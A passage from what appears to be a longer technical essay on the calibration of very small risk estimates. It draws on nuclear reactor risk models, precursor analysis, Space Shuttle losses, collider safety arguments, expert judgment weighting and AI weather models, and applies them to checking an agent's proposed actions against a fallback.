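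Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2 percent of the time, and a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity and fails 10 percent of the time. The core overheats only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the yearly frequency is

$$0.05 \times 0.02 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.000002$$

or once in 500,000 years. No one could check that figure by watching the reactor, but the four numbers behind it are easy to check. Most of the trouble comes from how the analyst combines them.

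For example, the same bad fuel could stop both generators. If one in 20 generator failures has a cause that also stops the other generator, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.00136. The operators might also misread their instruments and switch off a working pump. If they do this one time in five, the pump is unavailable 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. A flood might cut the power and disable both the generators and the pump, but the tree includes this only if an analyst thinks of it. Suppose such a flood comes once in 50,000 years.

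| What the model includes (each row adds to the one above) | Core damage events per million years |
|---|---|
| Independent equipment failures | 2 |
| Causes that stop both generators | 7 |
| Operators who switch off the pump | 19 |
| The flood | 39 |

The last figure is about 20 times the first, although each piece of equipment has the same reliability in both rows.

Real models are far larger and include many such effects. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues describe one in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018). This model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland includes more than 200 initiating events, 350 groups of parts that might fail from a shared cause and 142 human actions, and its documentation is over 10,000 pages long. They add that nobody can prove the list of accident sequences is complete.

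Analysts have often added accident scenarios to their risk models only after something happened. According to Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering American assessment published in 1975, gave only a cursory treatment of that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Analysts developed detailed fire models after learning from the fire. A French study later showed that, under some conditions, core damage could be about as likely during shutdown and low-power operation as at full power. The estimates for individual parts have been much more accurate. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates in the models generally agree with operating records, and that early guesses at the frequency of initiating events were too high. An analyst with well-calibrated probabilities for the parts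 can therefore still have a badly calibrated probability for an accident if the model omits some of the ways it could happen.

Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, describe a less obvious kind of shared cause. The usual calculation multiplies the rate of initiating events by the average share of the time that the protections are out of action. This is correct only if initiating events are no more likely to arrive when the protections are down. In general, the analyst has to add the covariance between the two:

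$$\text{frequency} = \overline{\lambda}\,\overline{q} + \mathrm{cov}(\lambda, q)$$

where λ is the rate of initiating events, *q* is the chance that the protections are down, and the bars denote averages over time. Suppose the backups are out of action 1 percent of the time on average, but 10 percent of the time during storms. If storms take up 1 percent of the year and cause half of all power losses, the backups will be down for about 5.5 percent of power losses, over five times the average.

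Wortman and colleagues conclude that calculated frequencies are too low and that regulators shouldn't use them. But the covariance could be negative if crews service the generators only in calm weather. Treating storms as separate initiating events, as Leibstadt's model does, also removes part of the error. Still, storms and earthquakes can damage the power supply and the backups together, so calculated frequencies are more likely to be too low than too high.

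### Core damage in the models and in practice

Core damage means, roughly, that a reactor's fuel is damaged badly enough for its radioactive material to endanger the public if it escaped. Engineers give its frequency per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Siu and colleagues collected the estimates that American operators had submitted for 61 reactors, mostly since 2008. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. Some estimates for new designs are as low as 1 in 25 million.

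Wheatley and colleagues counted five major core damage accidents at commercial plants in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The rate is 1 in 3,000 per reactor-year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The world has a little over 400 reactors, so adding eight more recent years without an accident would lower the rate only to about 1 in 3,600.

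One tsunami caused all three Fukushima reactor failures, so counting them as a single accident gives a fairer measure of how surprising the record is. If every reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year, the probability of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be 19 percent. At 1 in 20,000 the probability falls to 4 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. The higher model estimates are therefore compatible with the record, but 1 in 100,000 is hard to defend as an average for all the reactors that have ever run.

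The observed rate also depends on what one counts. Siu and colleagues compare several counts that researchers made after Fukushima:

| Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 11, including some at early and experimental reactors | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 6: the five above and Fermi 1, an early American reactor | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 |
| 4: Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima | 14,500 | 1 in 3,600 |
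| 3 at Fukushima, among reactors with similar containment only | 1,900 | 1 in 600 |

Siu and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reject comparing rates like these directly with the estimate for a particular plant. Such rates combine data from all reactors as if they were interchangeable, although risk estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten. They also include reactors from the 1970s as if those had today's equipment and procedures. Siu and colleagues consider the worldwide figures too coarse for formal regulatory decisions, but accept that a large gap can prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. For the United States alone, they count one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. This gives a 90 percent range from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, which includes most of the operators' estimates.

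The objection about changing plants is weaker against a prediction made at the time. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, note that the Reactor Safety Study put the risk of a core melt at an American reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. American reactors of the kind it covered had run for 432 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At the predicted rate, the chance of even one accident in that time was about 2 percent, yet the Three Mile Island accident happened. It could have been bad luck, but Benjamin and colleagues trace the accident mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, which the study had left out of its calculation for emergency cooling. They also point out that risk analyses of the time did not cover the kind of errors behind the Chernobyl accident, in which operators did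 things they should not have done.

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2018), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, think that the models do worst on the most serious accidents. Even with the more pessimistic model figures, they would have expected about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity in the history of nuclear power, and there were between two and four, depending on how one counts Fukushima. To get more data, they examined 99 incidents from 1952 to 2009 that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. The losses followed the power law

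$$\Pr(\text{loss} \ge S) = \frac{C}{S^{0.7}}$$

so a loss ten times as large is only about five times as rare. According to Sornette and colleagues, the models understate the frequency of losses above a billion dollars by about a factor of 100.

That comparison is rough because the incidents come from many kinds of nuclear facility, while the model curve dates from the 1970s and describes power reactors. Stronger evidence comes from the change after Chernobyl, when the rate of incidents fell by about 70 percent but the proportion that were severe did not change detectably. Operators seem to have become better at preventing incidents, but not much better at keeping them from becoming severe.

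Both explanations of the gap are probably right. The early models underestimated the risk of the early plants, and the plants have since improved, partly because accidents exposed what the models had missed. If the current estimates are accurate, that is partly because of what earlier accidents revealed, so their accuracy gives little reason to trust a new model.

When an operator proposes a change to a plant, the NRC looks at how much the change would raise or lower the core damage frequency. Siu and colleagues note that this difference is less sensitive to many modelling errors than the frequency before or after the change, because both frequencies come from the same model. The target theorem, which compares two options, benefits in the same way unless the model omits an accident that only the new action could cause.

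### Learning from near misses

Since core damage is so rare, the NRC also studies precursors, which are partial failures that would have led to core damage if further failures had followed. The analysis goes as follows:

1. Collect the reports that operators must file about faults and unusual events, and pick out the ones in which a safety system failed or an uncommon initiating event occurred.
2. For each one, take what actually went wrong as given and use an event tree to calculate the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed.
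3. Add up these conditional chances. An actual core damage accident usually counts as 1.
4. Divide the sum by the number of reactor-years in which the events occurred.

If *c*ᵢ is the conditional chance for the *i*-th precursor and *T* is the number of reactor-years, then

$$\text{core damage frequency} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_i c_i$$

The usual calculation multiplies the probability of a partial failure by the probability that the rest of the accident follows. Precursor analysis replaces the first probability with a count of the partial failures that have occurred.

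The simplest model of the reactor with two generators treats all failures as independent. If the power fails and only one generator starts, core damage would have required the working generator and the pump to fail too, so the conditional chance is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. If a monthly test finds that neither generator works, but the power has been on throughout, the fault will have lasted about two weeks on average, half the interval between tests. The chance of losing power in two weeks is about 0.0019, and multiplying by the pump's 0.1 chance of failure gives 0.00019. If a group of such reactors had ten events of the first kind and 20 of the second in 400 reactor-years, the estimated rate of core damage would be about 0.024/400, or 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year.

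Minarick and Kukielka (1982) carried out the first study of this kind for the NRC, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors. They classed 52 of these as significant because the chance of severe core damage, given the event, was at least about 1 in 1,000. Human error played a part in 38 percent of the 52. They estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, 34 to 90 times the core melt figure from the Reactor Safety Study.

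Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the total. The Browns Ferry fire and a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California also contributed heavily. In the preface, W. B. Cottrell, the director of the centre that ran the study, acknowledged that the estimate might be too low by a factor of 2 or 3, or too high by a factor of 10 or even 100.

The industry thought the estimate was much too high. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) describes criticisms by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. INPO complained that Minarick and Kukielka had treated some partial failures as complete ones and had included faults that crews found while testing equipment after maintenance. It also questioned adding an actual accident to the probabilities of accidents that never happened.

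The last complaint is weak, because ignoring near misses would discard most of the evidence. The complaint about partial failures is more serious. For the auxiliary feedwater system, which helps cool the reactor when its main water supply fails, Minarick and Kukielka used a failure probability of 1 in 900, while INPO used 1 in 4,700. The Reactor Safety Study had used 1 in 27,000.

The two sides disagreed even more about the Browns Ferry fire. Minarick and Kukielka gave it a 39 percent chance of leading to severe core damage, and INPO gave it less than 0.4 percent. Both used similar event trees, but INPO gave the plant a 95 percent chance of keeping its high-pressure cooling, for example, while Minarick and Kukielka gave it no chance. They disagreed about how well the crew and the remaining equipment would have coped with a fire that had already happened, so counting fires could not have resolved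 the disagreement.

Basin and colleagues worked for the company that had done much of the original study, so they had a stake in it, but they advised against treating the study's result as an absolute estimate of core damage frequency. They accepted the method for ranking precursors and comparing periods, and noted that repairs made after each event would make the figures a poor guide to the future.

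Wheatley and colleagues found that the American estimate fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island. This drop is good evidence that the plants became safer, since analysts used broadly the same method before and after. From 1980 onwards the estimate averages about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, close to the operators' own average of 1 in 20,000. This agreement is weaker evidence that the operators' models are calibrated, because the conditional probabilities used in the American estimate came from models of the same kind.

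In the generator example, including the shared cause raises the chance that the second generator fails, given that the first has, from 2 percent to 6.8 percent. This raises the conditional chance for the first kind of event from 0.002 to 0.0068. An analyst whose model omits shared causes will therefore underestimate the chance of core damage in both the ordinary calculation and the precursor analysis, and may be reassured when the two agree.

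The NRC still uses such models. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor now reviews 100 to 200 event reports a year and screens out about 85 percent of them. For most events, the threshold for a precursor is a chance of core damage, given the event, of at least 1 in a million. Analysts can adapt the models to unusual events and use what they learn to improve them, so they do find some omissions. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC finding that 30 percent of American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were missing from its models.

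Precursor analysis can still miss the event that matters most. For Japan, South Korea and India together, Wheatley and colleagues estimate a core damage frequency of about 1 in 740 per reactor-year. Without the reactor accidents and near misses caused by the 2011 tsunami, the estimate would be about 1 in 7,000. In December 1999, a storm had driven water over the dyke at the Blayais plant in France, flooding two reactor units and disabling some of their safety pumps. In *Qualitative PRA Insights from Operational Events*, Siu, Gifford and colleagues (2018) write that specialists now regard this flood as a precursor to Fukushima, but that it apparently had little effect on most risk analysts until after 2011. They add that the NRC's precursor analyses consider what would have happened if more equipment had failed at random, but not if the water had been higher.

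The builders of an agent could use precursors in the same way, for instance by counting pressure surges at the industrial plant. The chance that a surge bursts the vessel would still come from the prior, unless the builders tested some vessels to destruction.

### The Space Shuttle

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

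NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million under the managers' estimate and 39 percent under the engineers'.

Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA estimated what the risk had been at each stage. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays the results from the newspaper *Florida Today*. The chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. By 2011 it had fallen to 1 in 90. Benjamin and colleagues give a slightly lower figure from the published analysis, 1 in 12 for the first flight. By the 1 in 9 estimate, the engineers had understated the early risk by a factor of about 11 and the managers by a factor of about 11,000.

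The retrospective estimate also comes from a model, and the early flights are too few to confirm it. If the odds of losing the shuttle were 1 in 9 per flight and later 1 in 10, the chance that all 24 flights before Challenger's last would return safely was about 7 percent. So either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimate is somewhat too high. Even if it is too high, the managers' figure would still be far too low.

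According to Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), the Shuttle's risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and fell in steps after the two accidents revealed them. Engineers modeling a new system often assume instead that risk falls steadily with each flight. Benjamin and colleagues report that the total risk even rose by about 80 percent when NASA, responding to a directive from a workplace safety agency, stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, which nobody had expected.

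Benjamin and colleagues then tried to separate the risks that a good analyst could have calculated at the time from those that nobody had properly understood. They calculated the total risk by applying NASA's final model, which included everything learned from both accidents, to the Shuttle as it was before each flight. They calculated the known risk by repeating this as if the accidents had never happened. For the two causes the accidents had exposed, debris strikes during ascent and failure of a solid rocket motor, they replaced the high early probabilities with the much lower values analysts assigned at the end of the programme.

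Just before Challenger's last flight, the total risk was about five times the known risk. If the total was 1 in 10, a careful analyst at the time would have calculated about 1 in 50. Before the 87th flight, with the motor redesigned but the danger from foam still poorly understood, the total risk was about three times the known risk.

The low values are a guess at what analysts would have believed before the accidents. The method also counts only the dangers that were eventually discovered, so the true ratio could be higher. But if the accidents made NASA's analysts too pessimistic about the early motors and foam, the ratio is too high. Even so, a detailed model would probably have been wrong by a factor of about five, whereas the managers' figure, which seems to have rested on judgement rather than such a model, was wrong by a factor of thousands.

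### How large an error to allow for

Benjamin and colleagues made similar comparisons for other systems. For rockets with many launches, they could use the failure records directly, comparing the early failure rate with the rate after engineers had removed the unexpected faults.

| System | Total early risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Nuclear reactors, compared with the Reactor Safety Study | 4 to 10 |
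| Space Shuttle, before the 25th flight | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

The Soviet Union developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure. Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Based on such cases, Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk if the technology is familiar and the schedule relaxed. It is four times as large for new technology built in a hurry by an organization that gives cost or schedule the same priority as safety, and up to nine times as large in the worst conditions. They drop the margin only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk has levelled off.

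These are rules of thumb from a handful of programmes, mostly in spaceflight, and Benjamin and colleagues sorted the programmes into categories after seeing their outcomes. However, Cross and Vesely confirm the general pattern in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*. New launch vehicles have failed much more often in their early flights than risk assessments predicted, because analysts typically model a mature vehicle whose early faults have already been fixed.

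A tenfold underestimate of the risk would not matter much for a single use of the industrial plant's new settings. The chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, still far below the single-step break-even probability of 1 in 2,000. But the break-even probability per step falls as a proof covers more steps. At 100 steps it is about 1 in 100,000, so a tenfold underestimate would put the risk at about the break-even point. At 1,000 steps it is about 1 in a million, and even a twofold underestimate would make the fallback the better choice.

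But it would be optimistic to assume that a prior's estimate of one in a million is wrong by no more than a factor of ten. The rockets in the table had known risks of a few percent or more, so unknown risks of several percentage points were enough to multiply the total several times. Benjamin and colleagues argue for a ratio because safety measures often protect against more than their intended target. For example, after the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle in orbit to look for foam damage, and the photographs also revealed damage from micrometeoroids. Where measures are that general, reducing the known risks also reduces the unknown ones.

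However, an analyst can also reach an estimate of one in a million by multiplying several moderate probabilities, and this doesn't reduce the risk from a flood that the model omits. In the reactor example, the flood alone was ten times as likely to cause core damage as everything in the simplest model. The smaller the calculated risk, the larger the ratio of omitted risk to calculated risk is likely to be. The hundredfold gap that Sornette and colleagues found for the costliest nuclear accidents fits this pattern. When the calculated risk is one in a million, a mistake in the analysis may be the main risk.

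Most of the errors in these records are underestimates of risk. This may be partly because people are more likely to check a risk estimate after an accident than after decades without one. But estimates also tend to be low because leaving out an accident sequence can only lower the total, while an analyst who overestimates a pump's failure rate will usually find out from the maintenance records. When a fallback has run for years, people have usually seen many of its unexpected failures already, so the prior is likely to underestimate the risk of a new action by more than it underestimates the risk of the fallback.

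Experience reduces the unknown risks only if the system stays much the same. For the rockets and the Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each unexpected fault once they had found its cause. An agent that repeats one kind of action could improve in a similar way. If it keeps proposing new kinds of action, the risk of each is closer to that of a first flight. Its builders should then apply the margins for new systems, however long the agent has been running.

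## Judging probabilities of events that have never happened

An event that has never happened has no frequency to compare with the prior's probability, so the comparison has to use similar events, and people can disagree about which events are similar. Benjamin and colleagues took their margins for new systems from rockets, spacecraft and reactors. Anyone who applies those margins to an agent's new action is assuming that the action is similar to those systems.

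### Choosing what to compare a new event with

Suppose the suggester proposes to run the industrial plant at a higher pressure than ever before, with a new catalyst. An engineer looks through the records of similar plants for a failure rate.

| Past changes | Number | Catastrophes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes of settings | 100,000 | 5 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Changes that took the pressure above its previous maximum | 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 250 |
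| Changes that did this and also introduced a new catalyst | 10 | 0 | unknown |

The proposal fits the description in every row. The break-even probability is 1 in 2,000, so the rate in the first row favours the action and the rate in the second favours the fallback. The last row describes the proposal best, but it barely constrains the rate, because ten changes without a catastrophe are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 4.

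Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, which here would probably mean the second row. But the engineer could also narrow the class to changes made on a Tuesday, or at plants with a certain make of valve. She can defend her choice by pointing out that pressure, unlike the day of the week, can burst a vessel. Her probability then depends on a theory of how accidents happen as well as on a count of them.

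The builders of a prior still make this choice when they decide which variables affect the chance of catastrophe. If they leave out whether a pressure is unprecedented, their model will treat the proposal like any other change, and the suggester can use the 1 in 20,000 figure to prove that the action is better.

### The chance that the risk argument is wrong

When they have no suitable record, experts often calculate a probability from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of the event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

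$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

A risk report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. In one of their examples, a report gives this probability as one in a billion. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the overall probability is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

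The same correction reverses the verdict on the plant's new settings, to which the prior gives a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument for this figure is flawed, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.001$$

or 1 in 1,000, twice the break-even probability. Improving the prior's figure to one in a billion would make no practical difference.

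Ord and colleagues use error rates in science and medicine to estimate the chance of a flaw. Journals in the biomedical database MEDLINE had retracted about 1 paper in 16,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though such mistakes can be fatal. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11 percent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. Audits of working spreadsheets found errors in about 88 percent of them.

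These rates measure different things. Spreadsheet error rates include many harmless errors, and retraction rates miss many seriously flawed papers. Someone relying on a proof needs to know the chance of a flaw large enough to reverse its verdict, and estimating that from hospital charts or medical papers means choosing a comparison class again. Still, the figures make it hard to defend a chance of error as low as one in a million for any long argument that people have checked in the ordinary way.

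To get a better estimate, Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate (*T* is the statement that it is adequate), the model built from it may be inadequate (*M*), or the calculation may contain a mistake (*C* says that it doesn't). If mistakes in calculation are independent of the rest,

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of his time was missing a fact nobody yet knew, that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

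With the verifier, an error in the steps from the definition of EU to the final inequality is very unlikely. The verifier does not catch a wrong unit in the definition, or a faulty theory or model.

### The safety argument for particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on the risk from particle colliders, which very able experts had assessed. Colliders smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York, and again before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. They worried about a black hole that would swallow the planet, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

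The physicists' best reply is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with far more energy than any collider can produce, and these bodies are still there. This argument needs little theory about what the collisions might create. Its weakness is that a dangerous object made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight out of the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay.

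For black holes, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano filled the gap in 2008 with an argument in layers:

1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes would decay almost at once.
2. If they didn't decay, those made by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge. Matter would then slow them down, and the survival of the Earth would be good evidence of safety. Only black holes that were both stable and able to lose their charge would escape this argument.
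3. Even these would either take longer to consume the Earth than its natural lifetime, or grow quickly enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars as well. Such stars are dense enough to capture the black holes that cosmic rays produce, and astronomers see stars that have survived much longer than this would allow.

The Earth is in danger only if every layer fails. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all were wrong would be one in a million. As with the reactor's backup generators, though, a shared cause of failure could matter more. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single mistake undermined all the layers, the total chance of failure would be about 100 times larger.

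Ord and colleagues praise this structure but don't think it settles the matter. They generously assume only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the whole safety argument is flawed. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed has to be below 0.15 percent. They know of no argument that shows the chance is that low, and they asked for further work on the risk by a group that included experts from outside physics.

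The earlier arguments give some reason for caution. An influential analysis for RHIC put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument that the Earth's survival shows the risk is low. Even in a universe where planets are often destroyed this way, observers would exist only on the planets that happened to survive, and they would see much the same record as we do.

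Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the argument for the safety of black holes also changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might. A 2003 report by the European laboratory CERN relied on the black holes evaporating, but a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned this the next year, and CERN commissioned new work. All five members of its later safety group came from its own theory division. One CERN physicist who worked on a safety report called the reviews a "foregone conclusion", which Johnson reads as a possible sign of bias. The physicist also said that every new worry led back to the cosmic-ray argument, so the remark could equally be a sign of confidence in that argument.

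The arguments needed repair several times, but no repair showed the colliders to be dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction even lowered the upper limit on the risk, to less than one in a trillion per year. Flaws may therefore be common in such arguments while rarely making the conclusion false. Someone who uses a high rate of flaws for *P*(¬*A*) should not also assume that every flaw is likely to make the conclusion false.

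### How much depends on a guess

The obvious objection to the formula is that *P*(*X* | ¬*A*) is a guess. Nobody can list the unknown ways an argument might fail or say how often they would lead to catastrophe. If the estimate for the plant were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the total probability would be about 1 in 10,000, and the new settings would again be the better choice.

Ord and colleagues agree that we have very little idea of this probability. Their reply is to work backwards from the decision, as they did for the collider. The new settings are worth using only if the product of the two uncertain probabilities is below about 1 in 2,000:

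| Chance that the argument is flawed | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe if it is |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| Below 0.05% | any |

An engineer who can't put a figure on a probability can often judge whether it is above or below a threshold. Anyone who acts on the proof without making that judgement is still betting that the product is below 1 in 2,000. Price (2023) similarly argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the probabilities of new risks are often imprecise and contested, and have to come from experts' qualitative judgements, but that doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

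A clean record can replace part of the guess, as the 300 uneventful actions did for the engineer. If a flaw would mean a 10 percent chance of catastrophe on every run, 30 clean runs on a faithful test rig would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe per run from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23,000. The same runs would do little to rule out a flaw that causes a catastrophe only once in 100 runs.

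Doubt about an argument could just as well lower a calculated risk of 40 percent as raise it, but it is much more likely to raise a risk of one in a million, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that this method wouldn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the risks cancel. The target theorem makes this comparison explicit, because the doubt applies to the fallback as well. But a fallback that has run for years has a record to support it, while the new action has only the argument.

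### Questions with known answers

We can also judge a forecaster on an unanswerable question by asking them other questions whose answers we can check. Physics has a long record of this kind, because physicists publish an estimated error with each measurement and later measurements show how large the error was. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined this record in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors, both in individual measurements and in the recommended values that combined them. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his recommendation was off by four times its stated error and was less accurate than the one he had made in 1929.

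A modest understatement like this can make a small probability far too low. Suppose the prior's one-in-a-million figure comes from a bell curve for the peak pressure in the vessel, with the bursting point 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times what the builders thought, the chance of a burst is about 1 in 1,300, and the new settings are no longer worthwhile. If it is twice what they thought, the chance is about 1 in 115. The builders might not notice the smaller error in everyday operation, but it would still make the proof misleading.

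The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to combine experts' judgments by weighting each expert according to their answers to calibration questions. These questions come from the experts' field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. Each expert answers them along with the questions of real interest. For every quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they judge the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values fall below the low value, 45 percent in each of the two middle ranges, and 5 percent above the high value. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Cooke multiplies it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the product as the expert's weight. Experts whose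 calibration is too poor get no weight.

The weights can be very unequal. Suppose two experts answer the same 20 questions with equally narrow ranges. For the first expert, two correct answers fall below the low value, eight fall in each of the two middle ranges, and two fall above the high value, which gives a calibration score of about 0.62. For the second, five correct answers fall in each of the four ranges, which gives a score of about 0.00014. The first expert therefore gets over 4,000 times as much weight.

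In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke tested whether good performance on some questions carries over to others. They took 33 professional studies, weighted the experts by their performance on 80 percent of each study's calibration questions, and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. On a score that multiplies calibration by narrowness, the weighted forecasts beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If weighting made no difference, the chance of a result at least this good would be about 1 in 1,000.

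So performance carries over to some extent, at least to similar questions from the same study. But the weighted forecasts scored better overall because their ranges were much narrower, while the simple average was better calibrated. That makes weighting a poor choice for someone worried about a catastrophe, who would usually accept a wider range to avoid false confidence.

Twenty questions about 5 and 95 percent limits also can't test a probability of one in a million. By the rule of three, even a claim of 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 answered questions to check. The record can show whether a forecaster's ranges tend to be too narrow, and the bell curve shows why this matters so much for more extreme events. The builders could test the prior in the same way on measurements they didn't use to build it. They would still be assuming that it is no more overconfident about the plant's unexplored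 settings than about quantities already measured.

### Holding back the extremes

The builders can test that assumption by developing a forecaster from ordinary cases and checking how well it predicts extreme ones. Weather researchers have done this on a large scale, because AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather, which may include nothing like the next great storm.

The cleanest experiment is by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of one AI model, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data, and others learned from data with the strong tropical cyclones (Categories 3 to 5) removed, either worldwide or in one ocean basin. They then tested the versions on forecasting Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All the versions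 were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones anywhere could not forecast the Category 5 storms. According to a summary by the research group, the models could to some extent use strong storms in one basin to forecast those in another.

The most worrying result for someone who has a proof of expected utility is that the models were equally accurate on ordinary weather, so no test on everyday cases would have revealed which one would fail. The partial success across basins suggests that an event can be new in one place and familiar in another. Dubai's record rainfall of 2024 may be an example. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, note that the AI model GraphCast predicted the rainfall well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes in other regions.

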